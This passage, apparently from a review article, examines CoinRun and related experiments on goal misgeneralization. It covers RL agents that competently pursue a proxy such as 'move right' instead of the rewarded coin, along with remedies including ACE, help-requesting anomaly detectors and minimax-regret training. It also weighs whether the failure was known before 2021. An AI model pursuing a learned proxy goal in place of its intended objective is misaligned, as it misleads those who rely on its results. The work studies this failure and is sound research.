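Unlike the original team's agents that trained with randomly placed coins in 2 per cent of levels, DeepMind's agent had never seen a coin in the first four fifths of a level, so its test was still out-of-distribution. It could have learned to run to the last fifth before looking for a coin, which would have failed when the coin lay earlier. But the agent sees only part of a level at a time, so it may have had no easy way to tell when it had reached the last fifth. Heading for a coin whenever one appeared was probably easier to learn.

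Both remedies make the end of the level a less reliable guide to the reward, but by very different amounts. DeepMind's coin positions came in steps of 10 per cent. If the range began at 80 per cent, the coin would have been at 80, 90 or 100 per cent of the level's length, and so away from the end in two thirds of the levels. The earlier formula for the reward that a coin-blind agent loses, q(1 − a), gives a rough comparison. With the chance a of touching a moved coin by accident again set at 0.5, the loss in the original team's levels was about 1 per cent of the available reward. In DeepMind's levels, where the share q of moved coins is about two thirds, the loss is

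0.67 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

or about a third of the reward. The true value of a may differ between the two, but training clearly pushed much harder towards the coin in DeepMind's experiment, even though the coins stayed near the end.

A similar change did less in the original team's first maze, so the amount of variety an agent needs probably depends on the game.

### The agent that got 59 per cent of the coins

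In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and four colleagues trained a standard agent for as long as the original team had, on the same number of levels, and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. As a baseline, they used a simple program that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. The program got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time.

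The difference of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be explained by a lucky selection of levels. If both agents played 50,000 levels, the standard error is about 0.3 points. But the trained agent can also see hazards, so it survives longer and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole difference. They also watched the agent play and saw it move past coins and keep going right.

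A fairer baseline would avoid hazards as well as the trained agent but be unable to see the coin, like DeepMind's agent in the levels with invisible coins. Because the random program can't see anything, 55.50 per cent is probably less than a skilful agent would get by accident. One of the original researchers confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues that the earlier paper had used a different baseline, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

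### Learning about the coin without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues then tried to repair the agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), draws on diversification, in which researchers train several models that fit the known data but rely on different features. Here the models should differ in whether they tie the reward to the coin or to the right-hand end of the level. An unlabelled picture of a coin in the middle of a level separates the two hypotheses, because only the coin hypothesis predicts a reward there.

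The procedure had four steps:

1. After training on ordinary levels, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly moving right, and saved the pictures from the first 50 steps of each.
2. The algorithm compared these pictures with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One corresponded to the right-hand end and the other to the coin.
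3. A person looked at a typical high-scoring picture for each hypothesis and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis in place of a real reward.

A "prudent" version left out the human choice and trained on the average of the two hypotheses.

| Agent | What it received from the new levels | Coins collected |
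|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | Nothing | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | Nothing | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | Pictures | 65.42% |
| ACE agent | Pictures and one human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent's success rate at getting the coin was 12.6 percentage points higher than the standard agent's, which removed about 31 per cent of the misses. Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement, but they are comparing the agents' leads over the random program, which were 16.20 points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. The ACE agent still missed 28 per cent of the coins, so the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, is an overstatement. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how many of the misses were deaths, or how well an agent would have done if it had trained on moved coins with the real reward. Without those figures, it is hard to know how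 much of the remaining failure was due to the agent pursuing the wrong goal.

The person's choice is only one bit of information, but it tells the agent which goal is correct. The prudent version is therefore the better test of learning without new reward information, and it beat the standard agent by 6.3 points. Its objective may have lowered its score. Touching the coin ends the level, so to score under both hypotheses, the agent has to go to the right-hand end first and then come back for the coin.

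This experiment also helps to show whether CoinRun fits the definition of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues apply the term only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a little further training would be enough. The 100,000 extra steps made a difference even though they were 0.05 per cent of the 200 million that the standard agent trained for, which suggests that CoinRun agents meet this condition.

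The algorithm itself is harder to judge because ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues do not explain how it arrives at its hypotheses. Armstrong and one co-author listed a company, Aligned AI, as their affiliation. The researchers tested only one game, CoinRun. Their result shows that this agent could learn from pictures without rewards to collect more moved coins. Whether the method works for less obvious proxies is an open question.

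### An agent that asks for help

Trinh and colleagues assumed that an agent may have learned the wrong goal, and studied whether it could hand over to a supervisor in time. They ran an agent trained on ordinary levels in levels with moved coins, using 1,000 seeds. Whenever it asked for help, a second agent trained with moved coins chose the action for that step. The first agent was not penalized for asking, but the researchers recorded how often it asked and compared methods at equal rates of asking.

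Their simplest methods relied on the agent's uncertainty. The agent asked for help if, for example, even its most probable action had an unusually low probability. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded these probabilities in ordinary levels. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked at about 20 per cent of steps. All five measures of uncertainty they tried improved the agent's score, and none did significantly better than the others.

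However, the agent made most of its requests too late, at the right-hand wall after it had passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues therefore tried Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detection method that learns to place ordinary observations close to a central point and treats a large distance from that point as a sign of an anomaly. One detector received the game picture and scored only slightly better than the uncertainty methods. Another received the numbers from the second-to-last layer of the agent's policy and did clearly better, but its requests were not related to the appearance of a coin either.

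Asking for help at random led to significantly higher scores than the uncertainty methods and about the same scores as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that timing explains this. To use invented numbers, suppose the character reaches the wall after 100 of 1,000 steps, and the agent can ask for help 50 times. If it asks at random, it will make about 5 requests on the way to the wall, when the second agent can still steer towards a coin ahead. If it asks only when uncertain, and becomes uncertain only at the wall, it will make no requests before getting there.

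Scores rose when the agent could ask for help, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that asking can reduce goal misgeneralization. But random requests also raised scores, because a better-trained agent was then making some of the decisions. The other scores would therefore have risen even if the agent never recognized an unfamiliar situation.

In their abstract, Trinh and colleagues write that methods based on the agent's internal state wait until it has made a mistake. This is true of the uncertainty methods, but the detector that used the policy's internal numbers triggered requests for help throughout the level. Its problem was that it did not respond to the coin.

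Better-timed handovers would have helped a great deal. The two controllers trained on moved coins to decide when to hand over did far better than every other method, and better than the second agent playing alone. Trinh and colleagues treat these controllers as an upper limit because designers usually can't train on the situations in which a system will fail.

### How the example spread

Rohin Shah helped publicize the result in 2021 by highlighting it in his *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI alignment research. He especially liked the CoinRun experiment because it showed so clearly that the agent's capabilities were robust and its objective was not. The original team released its altered games, which Trinh and colleagues later used. By 2023, Armstrong and colleagues were calling CoinRun one of the "key standard challenges in goal misgeneralisation". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose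 Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it a "well-known toy example" and use it to explain how an AI system could learn the wrong goal from a correct reward.

The descriptions of what the agent does with the coin are similar, but some don't mention that it often collects the coin by accident.

| Text | What the agent does with a moved coin | Mentions accidental coins? |
|---|---|---|
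| Rohin Shah's newsletter, 2021 | Ignores it | No |
| Langosco and colleagues, 2022 | "Often skips" it, or "generally ignores" it completely | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues, 2022 | Typically ignores it | Yes |
| *CoinRun*, 2023 | Runs past it, or picks it up by accident | Yes |
| Trinh and colleagues, 2024 | Completely ignores it | No |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Ignores it | No |

"Ignores the coin" is a fair description of what guides the agent, and DeepMind's test with invisible coins supports it. But someone who reads only that summary could easily assume that the agent hardly ever gets the coin, when it got almost six out of ten in the 2023 rerun. Selected videos can give the same impression. Shah and colleagues label the main clips on their website as cherry-picked and link to randomly selected ones.

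The retellings also simplify the agent's goal. Bengio and colleagues write that it learned to go to the end of the level, but the original team's agents ran straight through a permeable end wall, which fits "move right" better. Rohin Shah wrote in his newsletter that both the policy and the value function respond much more to the right-hand wall than to the coin, though the evidence for this came mainly from the value function. Bengio and colleagues also describe goal misgeneralization in general as a mismatch between the training goal and the AI's internal representation of its goal, but the CoinRun experiments did not identify such a representation.

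Some accounts omit how much a little variety in training helped, and others exaggerate it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues write that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels prevented the failure. Langosco and colleagues reported a large improvement at 2 per cent but further improvement at higher percentages, so some failures remained at 2 per cent.

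CoinRun shows that goal misgeneralization can happen, but not how often to expect it. After describing the example, Bengio and colleagues remark that such failures are "not unlikely", because deployment always differs from training in some way. That may be true, but it needs other evidence. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to produce the failure and so are weak evidence of how likely it is. They suggest measuring how often agents fail in this way when researchers vary the features that stayed fixed in training. The CoinRun tests mostly varied only one such feature, the coin's position.

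### From CoinRun to mazes

CoinRun is still used, though not always for research on goals. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025), for example, trains a model on recordings of the game to generate playable scenes, and compares recordings of a random agent with those of a trained one. Two recent studies of how goals generalize use small mazes instead, where researchers can more easily control what varies.

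Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what happens when levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal are rare in training. Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, so an agent can do almost perfectly while failing on all of these levels. They proposed training against an adversary that selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest:

regret = best possible reward in a level − the agent's reward in that level

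An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese isn't in the usual corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training brings the agent's worst-case regret within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward will be within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes the agent can observe the whole level, and they give a slightly weaker result for agents that can't.

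In their experiments, ordinary training needed separating levels to make up about 10 per cent of all levels in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third. The original CoinRun team had tried no share between 0 and 2 per cent. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. But in a game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. An adversary can also select only from levels that exist, so in ordinary CoinRun, where the coin never moves, it would first need a way to create levels with the coin elsewhere.

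Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goals an agent would pursue in unfamiliar situations. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, either one object or two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Object scores based on some of an agent's choices correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

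That percentage measures only how consistent the choices were. To predict the choices from training alone, which is harder, Brown and Young built a model with a few variables that change as training rewards one object or another, and fitted it to a larger set of 298 agents. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. The model performed better than the alternatives they tried, although one that ignored the order of training came close. Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random seed and used a single type of network. Their tests also offered a choice between two visible objects, whereas a CoinRun agent has to choose between an object and a direction.

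## Whether the failure was already known before 2021

Researchers knew well before 2021 that an agent can rely on a cue that accompanies the reward in training but not elsewhere. The CoinRun team claimed to have demonstrated something more specific, so an earlier experiment counts as the same finding only if the researchers separated the cue from the reward and the agent then followed the cue competently and lost reward as a result. Most earlier work on CoinRun and Procgen does not meet this standard, but a DeepMind report from March 2021, two months before the team's preprint, comes close.

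### Timers, clouds and other irrelevant details

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that associate reward with irrelevant parts of the picture. It uses the term "observational overfitting" for cases where a game's rules stay the same and only its appearance changes from level to level.

Their first example comes from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark, where agents earned reward for moving right. The agents trained on 47 levels and were tested on 11 others. Saliency maps suggested that they relied heavily on the timer in the corner of the screen, which tracks progress well when an agent plays the same levels in much the same way each time. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character advances. An agent that saw only the timer and score display still reached the training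 target of 5,000 points.

The researchers then covered the display, which had misled the agents, with a black rectangle during training. Average scores on the unseen levels rose by only about 10 per cent, from 1,052 to 1,141 for Nature-CNN and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA-CNN, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs.

The timer in Sonic and the right-hand end of a CoinRun level both correlate with progress, but only the right-hand end is a place an agent can go. An agent that relies on the timer can learn which moves work at which moment, and those moves fail on a new level. Song and colleagues do not describe Sonic agents that played skilfully towards something other than the reward. The Sonic benchmark rewarded moving right, so an agent with the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right would have been pursuing the intended goal.

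To study the problem more generally, the researchers described what an agent sees as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here s is the state of the game, including the positions of the objects. The function f produces the part of the picture that works the same way in every level, g_θ produces the part that is specific to level θ, and h combines the two parts.

They first applied this to a linear control problem, in which a controller observes a system and has to steer it at the lowest cost. Suppose the best command in state s is Ps, where P is a matrix. A controller that trains on a single level can work out the state from either part of the observation, or from a mixture of both:

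command = αPs + (1 − α)Ps = Ps

The first term uses the shared part and the second uses the level-specific part. Every value of α gives perfect results in training, much as every split of credit between coin and wall did in the 2020 study's example. In a new level, the level-specific part encodes the state differently, so the second term becomes noise. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent (the usual way of adjusting a network's parameters) can't remove this term, so the controller must do worse on new levels.

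This controller steers badly, whereas a CoinRun agent runs skilfully to the wrong place. The controller's misleading cue changes from level to level, so training on more levels makes it less useful. Running right, by contrast, works in every ordinary CoinRun level, so training on more of them would not make it less reliable.

Song and colleagues used CoinRun to compare neural networks. They trained 16 designs, most of them from image classification, on 100 levels. All 16 scored at least 9 out of 10 points on those levels and between 2.5 and 6.5 on unseen ones. In a second experiment, with unlimited training levels, larger fully connected networks generalized better than smaller ones. Both experiments used the ordinary benchmark, with the coin in its usual place.

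### New backgrounds, same coin

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, changed CoinRun between training and testing. In their simplest experiment, agents trained on one level for 100 million steps and then played in front of unfamiliar backgrounds. The table shows how often some of these agents got the coin.

| Training method | Familiar background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
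| Ordinary PPO | 100% | 34.6% |
| PPO with dropout | 100% | 25.3% |
| PPO with L2 regularization | 98.3% | 34.1% |
| PPO with random colour changes | 100% | 43.1% |
| Network randomization | 100% | 78.1% |

Dropout and L2 regularization had helped Cobbe and colleagues' agents with unfamiliar levels, but did not help here. The researchers' own method passes each picture through an extra layer with random weights, which are redrawn at every round of training. This keeps changing the colours and textures but leaves the layout recognizable, so the agent learns to depend less on colour and texture. The method also trains the network to produce similar internal features for the original and altered pictures.

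Lee and colleagues describe the coin as lying at the far right of the map. They changed only the style of backgrounds, floors and objects, and measured whether the agent got the coin. Because the coin was still at the end, almost every miss was a capability failure.

The third study appeared in February 2021 and bears on the difference between actor and critic. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two levels of the Procgen game Ninja that begin with equivalent scenes. A trained agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. The best first action is the same in both, but the correct value estimates differ. With a reward of 10 and CoinRun's discount factor of 0.999, they would be

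10 × 0.999²⁴ ≈ 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 9.51

The opening scene gives no general clue to a level's length. To estimate accurately, the critic has to memorize details such as the colour of the background. If it shares layers with the actor, those details can affect the actor's choices on new levels. Raileanu and Fergus therefore used separate networks for the actor and the critic. They also trained the actor's image-processing layers so that another network could not predict from their output which of two pictures came earlier in an episode.

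They anticipated part of what the CoinRun team found, that the critic may depend on features that matter little to the actor. But the misleading cue in their example is the background, and their Procgen agents trained on 200 levels and were tested on unseen levels from the same generator. They note that the goal in Ninja is "always to [the agent's] right" and give this as a reason why moving right is the best action. A policy that ran right and ignored the goal would have passed their tests, and it would have had little need for the level-specific details they were trying to remove.

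### The agent that followed the floor

Outside these games, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine had described a related problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Their best-known illustration is a driving program that learns by copying a person and can see a brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program may learn to brake when it sees the light, and then fail to brake for a pedestrian. The program follows a misleading cue, but it learns from demonstrations rather than from a reward, and its failure is simply bad driving rather than skilled pursuit of the wrong goal.

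A much closer precedent is *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021), the DeepMind report from March. One of its authors, Vladimir Mikulik, had written the forum post on two kinds of robustness that supplied part of the CoinRun team's theory. The researchers built six small grid worlds to show how changing an agent's environment can reveal what drives it.

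In the first, an agent walks through a T-shaped maze and can turn left or right at the junction. A pill at the end of one arm gives a reward, and the episode finishes when the agent reaches the end of either arm. The floor is grass or sand. One agent trained on mazes where the type of floor always indicated which arm held the pill, and another trained on all four combinations of floor and arm. Déletang and colleagues then set the pill's position and the floor independently. They estimated the following probabilities from 1,000 runs.

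| Test and choice | Agent trained with matching floor | Agent trained on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Usual pairing, pill on the left: goes left | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Usual pairing, pill on the right: goes right | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Pill set to the left regardless of floor: goes left | 53.6% | 99.6% |
| Pill set to the right regardless of floor: goes right | 47.3% | 99.6% |
| Floor set to the type that used to mean left: goes left | 99.6% | 51.5% |
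| Floor set to the type that used to mean right: goes right | 98.7% | 49.7% |

In ordinary mazes, both agents almost always got the pill. When the pill and the floor no longer matched, the first agent still walked to the end that the floor had indicated in training, and got the pill about half the time. It could still cross the maze as well as before, so by the standard the CoinRun team applied to its own runs, this is goal misgeneralization.

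Déletang and colleagues present the result as a case of relying on an accidental correlation, which they call a very common phenomenon. They do not contrast it with an agent that loses its abilities. Their maze would have been poorly suited to that comparison, because walking down a corridor takes little skill and any agent that keeps walking ends up at one end or the other. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past saws, enemies and chasms even to reach the wrong place. Déletang and colleagues also built the correlation into their training mazes, as the CoinRun team did in its maze experiments but not in CoinRun.

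Two of the other grid worlds also resemble the team's later experiments. In one, the researchers trained an agent with the reward always in the southern quarter of a room, then moved the reward elsewhere. The agent collected it in 98.6 per cent of runs when it lay in the south, 71.1 per cent in the west, 50.7 per cent in the east and 23.0 per cent in the north. This is very nearly a relocated-coin test, but the researchers recorded only whether the agent got the reward, so the unsuccessful runs might have ended with the agent waiting in the south or wandering at random.

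In the other experiment, a reward lay behind a door, and an agent trained only with the door closed learned to fetch the key first. When the door was open, it still fetched the key in 99.6 per cent of runs. The Keys and Chests agent similarly went on collecting keys it didn't need. But the detour rarely made the DeepMind agent miss its reward, so the experiment doesn't meet the condition that reward in the test must be low.

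### What a survey of the field would have predicted

In November 2021, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues published *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which the CoinRun team later cited for research on generalization. It reviews 55 environments in which agents must handle unfamiliar levels without further training, and classifies each by what varies between its levels: the starting state, the rules for how the world responds, the appearance, or the reward. It lists Procgen, which includes CoinRun, under starting state and appearance.

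Moving the coin changes only the starting state, because touching it still earns the same reward. Variation in the starting state was the most common kind in the survey, present in 42 of the 55 environments. The relocated-coin test was therefore a familiar kind of test, but it was unusual because it varied the coin's position, which the generator had kept fixed.

Kirk and colleagues criticize benchmarks that give researchers control only over a seed. The seed determines every feature of a level at once, so researchers can vary only the number of levels the agent trains on. To test a particular feature, they have to label the generated levels or modify the generator. Kirk and colleagues recommend environments that generate some features automatically and let researchers control others. The CoinRun team had to do this kind of extra work when it modified OpenAI's generator to move the coin.

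The survey's terms also help describe how far the test departed from training. Suppose the coin and the end are both 80 steps away in one training level and both 220 steps away in another. In the test, the coin is 80 steps away and the end is 220. Both distances appeared in training, but never in this combination. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation, and warn that if two features always vary together in training, a policy can't learn that they may vary independently. If we instead measure the coin's position as a share of the level's length, training contains a single value, 100 per cent, and every other position is extrapolation. The researchers see no reason to expect standard methods to handle values absent from training.

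Under either description, a reader of the survey would have expected agents to collect fewer coins. But the survey's categories describe differences between levels, and the reader could not have used them to predict what the agent would do. It might have stopped at an unfamiliar mid-level coin, jumped into a chasm or run on to the end. Kirk and colleagues object to reporting generalization as a single number and suggest separate scores for different kinds of change. Even with those scores, average rewards would not distinguish an agent that dies from one that runs past the coin.

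### An old problem or a new finding

The 2022 paper itself gives some support to the view that the failure was already known. In the related work section, Langosco and colleagues cite research on shortcuts and spurious correlations, in which a network relies on features that happen to predict the right answer in its training data. They also cite research on underspecification, in which many different solutions fit the training data equally well. They concede that their CoinRun and maze environments are underspecified, and that goal misgeneralization is "unavoidable" there if the learning algorithm's built-in biases don't match what the designers want. The remedy they tested, more varied training levels, is also a familiar remedy for spurious correlations.

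The 2021 paper credits Hubinger and colleagues and Mikulik as perhaps the first to distinguish explicitly between losing an ability and pursuing the wrong goal. It also traces informal discussion of related worries back to 2016 and mentions an earlier term, "reward-result gap", that Jan Leike and colleagues used in 2018. On this view, the paper gave a new name to a known problem and illustrated it with a video game.

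The argument that the failure was new depends on how the agent behaves when it fails. Unfamiliar backgrounds and a moved coin can both reduce an agent's score, but an agent facing unfamiliar backgrounds may die at an early saw, while one facing a moved coin crosses the whole level. An agent that fails competently can also do more damage, so a name that distinguishes the two failures is useful even if their causes are related. Langosco and colleagues write that earlier work on unfamiliar settings had "largely failed" to make this distinction. Rohin Shah praised the CoinRun experiment in 2021 for making the distinction so clear.

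Langosco and colleagues add that the difference is easier to study in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning. An agent's abilities correspond roughly to knowing how its environment works, and its goal to what it treats as rewarding. A classifier only gives an answer, so the two are harder to separate. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained a network on pictures of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Its accuracy fell from 95.0 to 40.3 per cent. If the test contained equal numbers of both animals, that is worse than guessing, so the network was probably following brightness. Its answers fit the description that it had become bad at recognizing animals, but also the description that it was still good at sorting them by brightness. In CoinRun, an observer can watch the character clear a chasm and then pass the coin, which makes its abilities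 easier to distinguish from its goal.

The sceptics are right that CoinRun agents run past the coin because the end of the level predicted the reward equally well in training, and that researchers already understood this kind of ambiguity. But researchers could not tell from this whether a trained agent would keep its skill when the coin was no longer at the end of the level. The T-maze had given a small example of an agent that did, and the CoinRun team gave a much more convincing one, in a demanding game whose training levels it had not altered. The team also counted incompetence and misdirected competence as separate outcomes, which none of the earlier studies discussed here had done.

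The claim to be first is therefore reasonable if it includes the word "explicit", because Déletang and colleagues did not present their agent as an example of a separate kind of failure. The main text of the 2022 paper leaves that word out, which makes the claim too strong, because a published experiment had already shown an agent competently following a proxy and missing the reward.

The paper does not cite the DeepMind report by Déletang and colleagues, or the studies of observational overfitting, network randomization, separate value networks and causal confusion. It does cite the survey by Kirk and colleagues and thanks Robert Kirk for comments on drafts, so the team did not ignore the field. Most of the omissions matter little because those experiments measured something else. Omitting the DeepMind report is more serious because readers needed it to judge the paper's claim to be first.

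Some members of the team knew of the report at some point. Lee Sharkey cites it by name on a slide in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, a talk he gave on work with Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and others. The talk is undated, so it doesn't show whether they knew of the report when they wrote the 2021 preprint or the 2022 paper.
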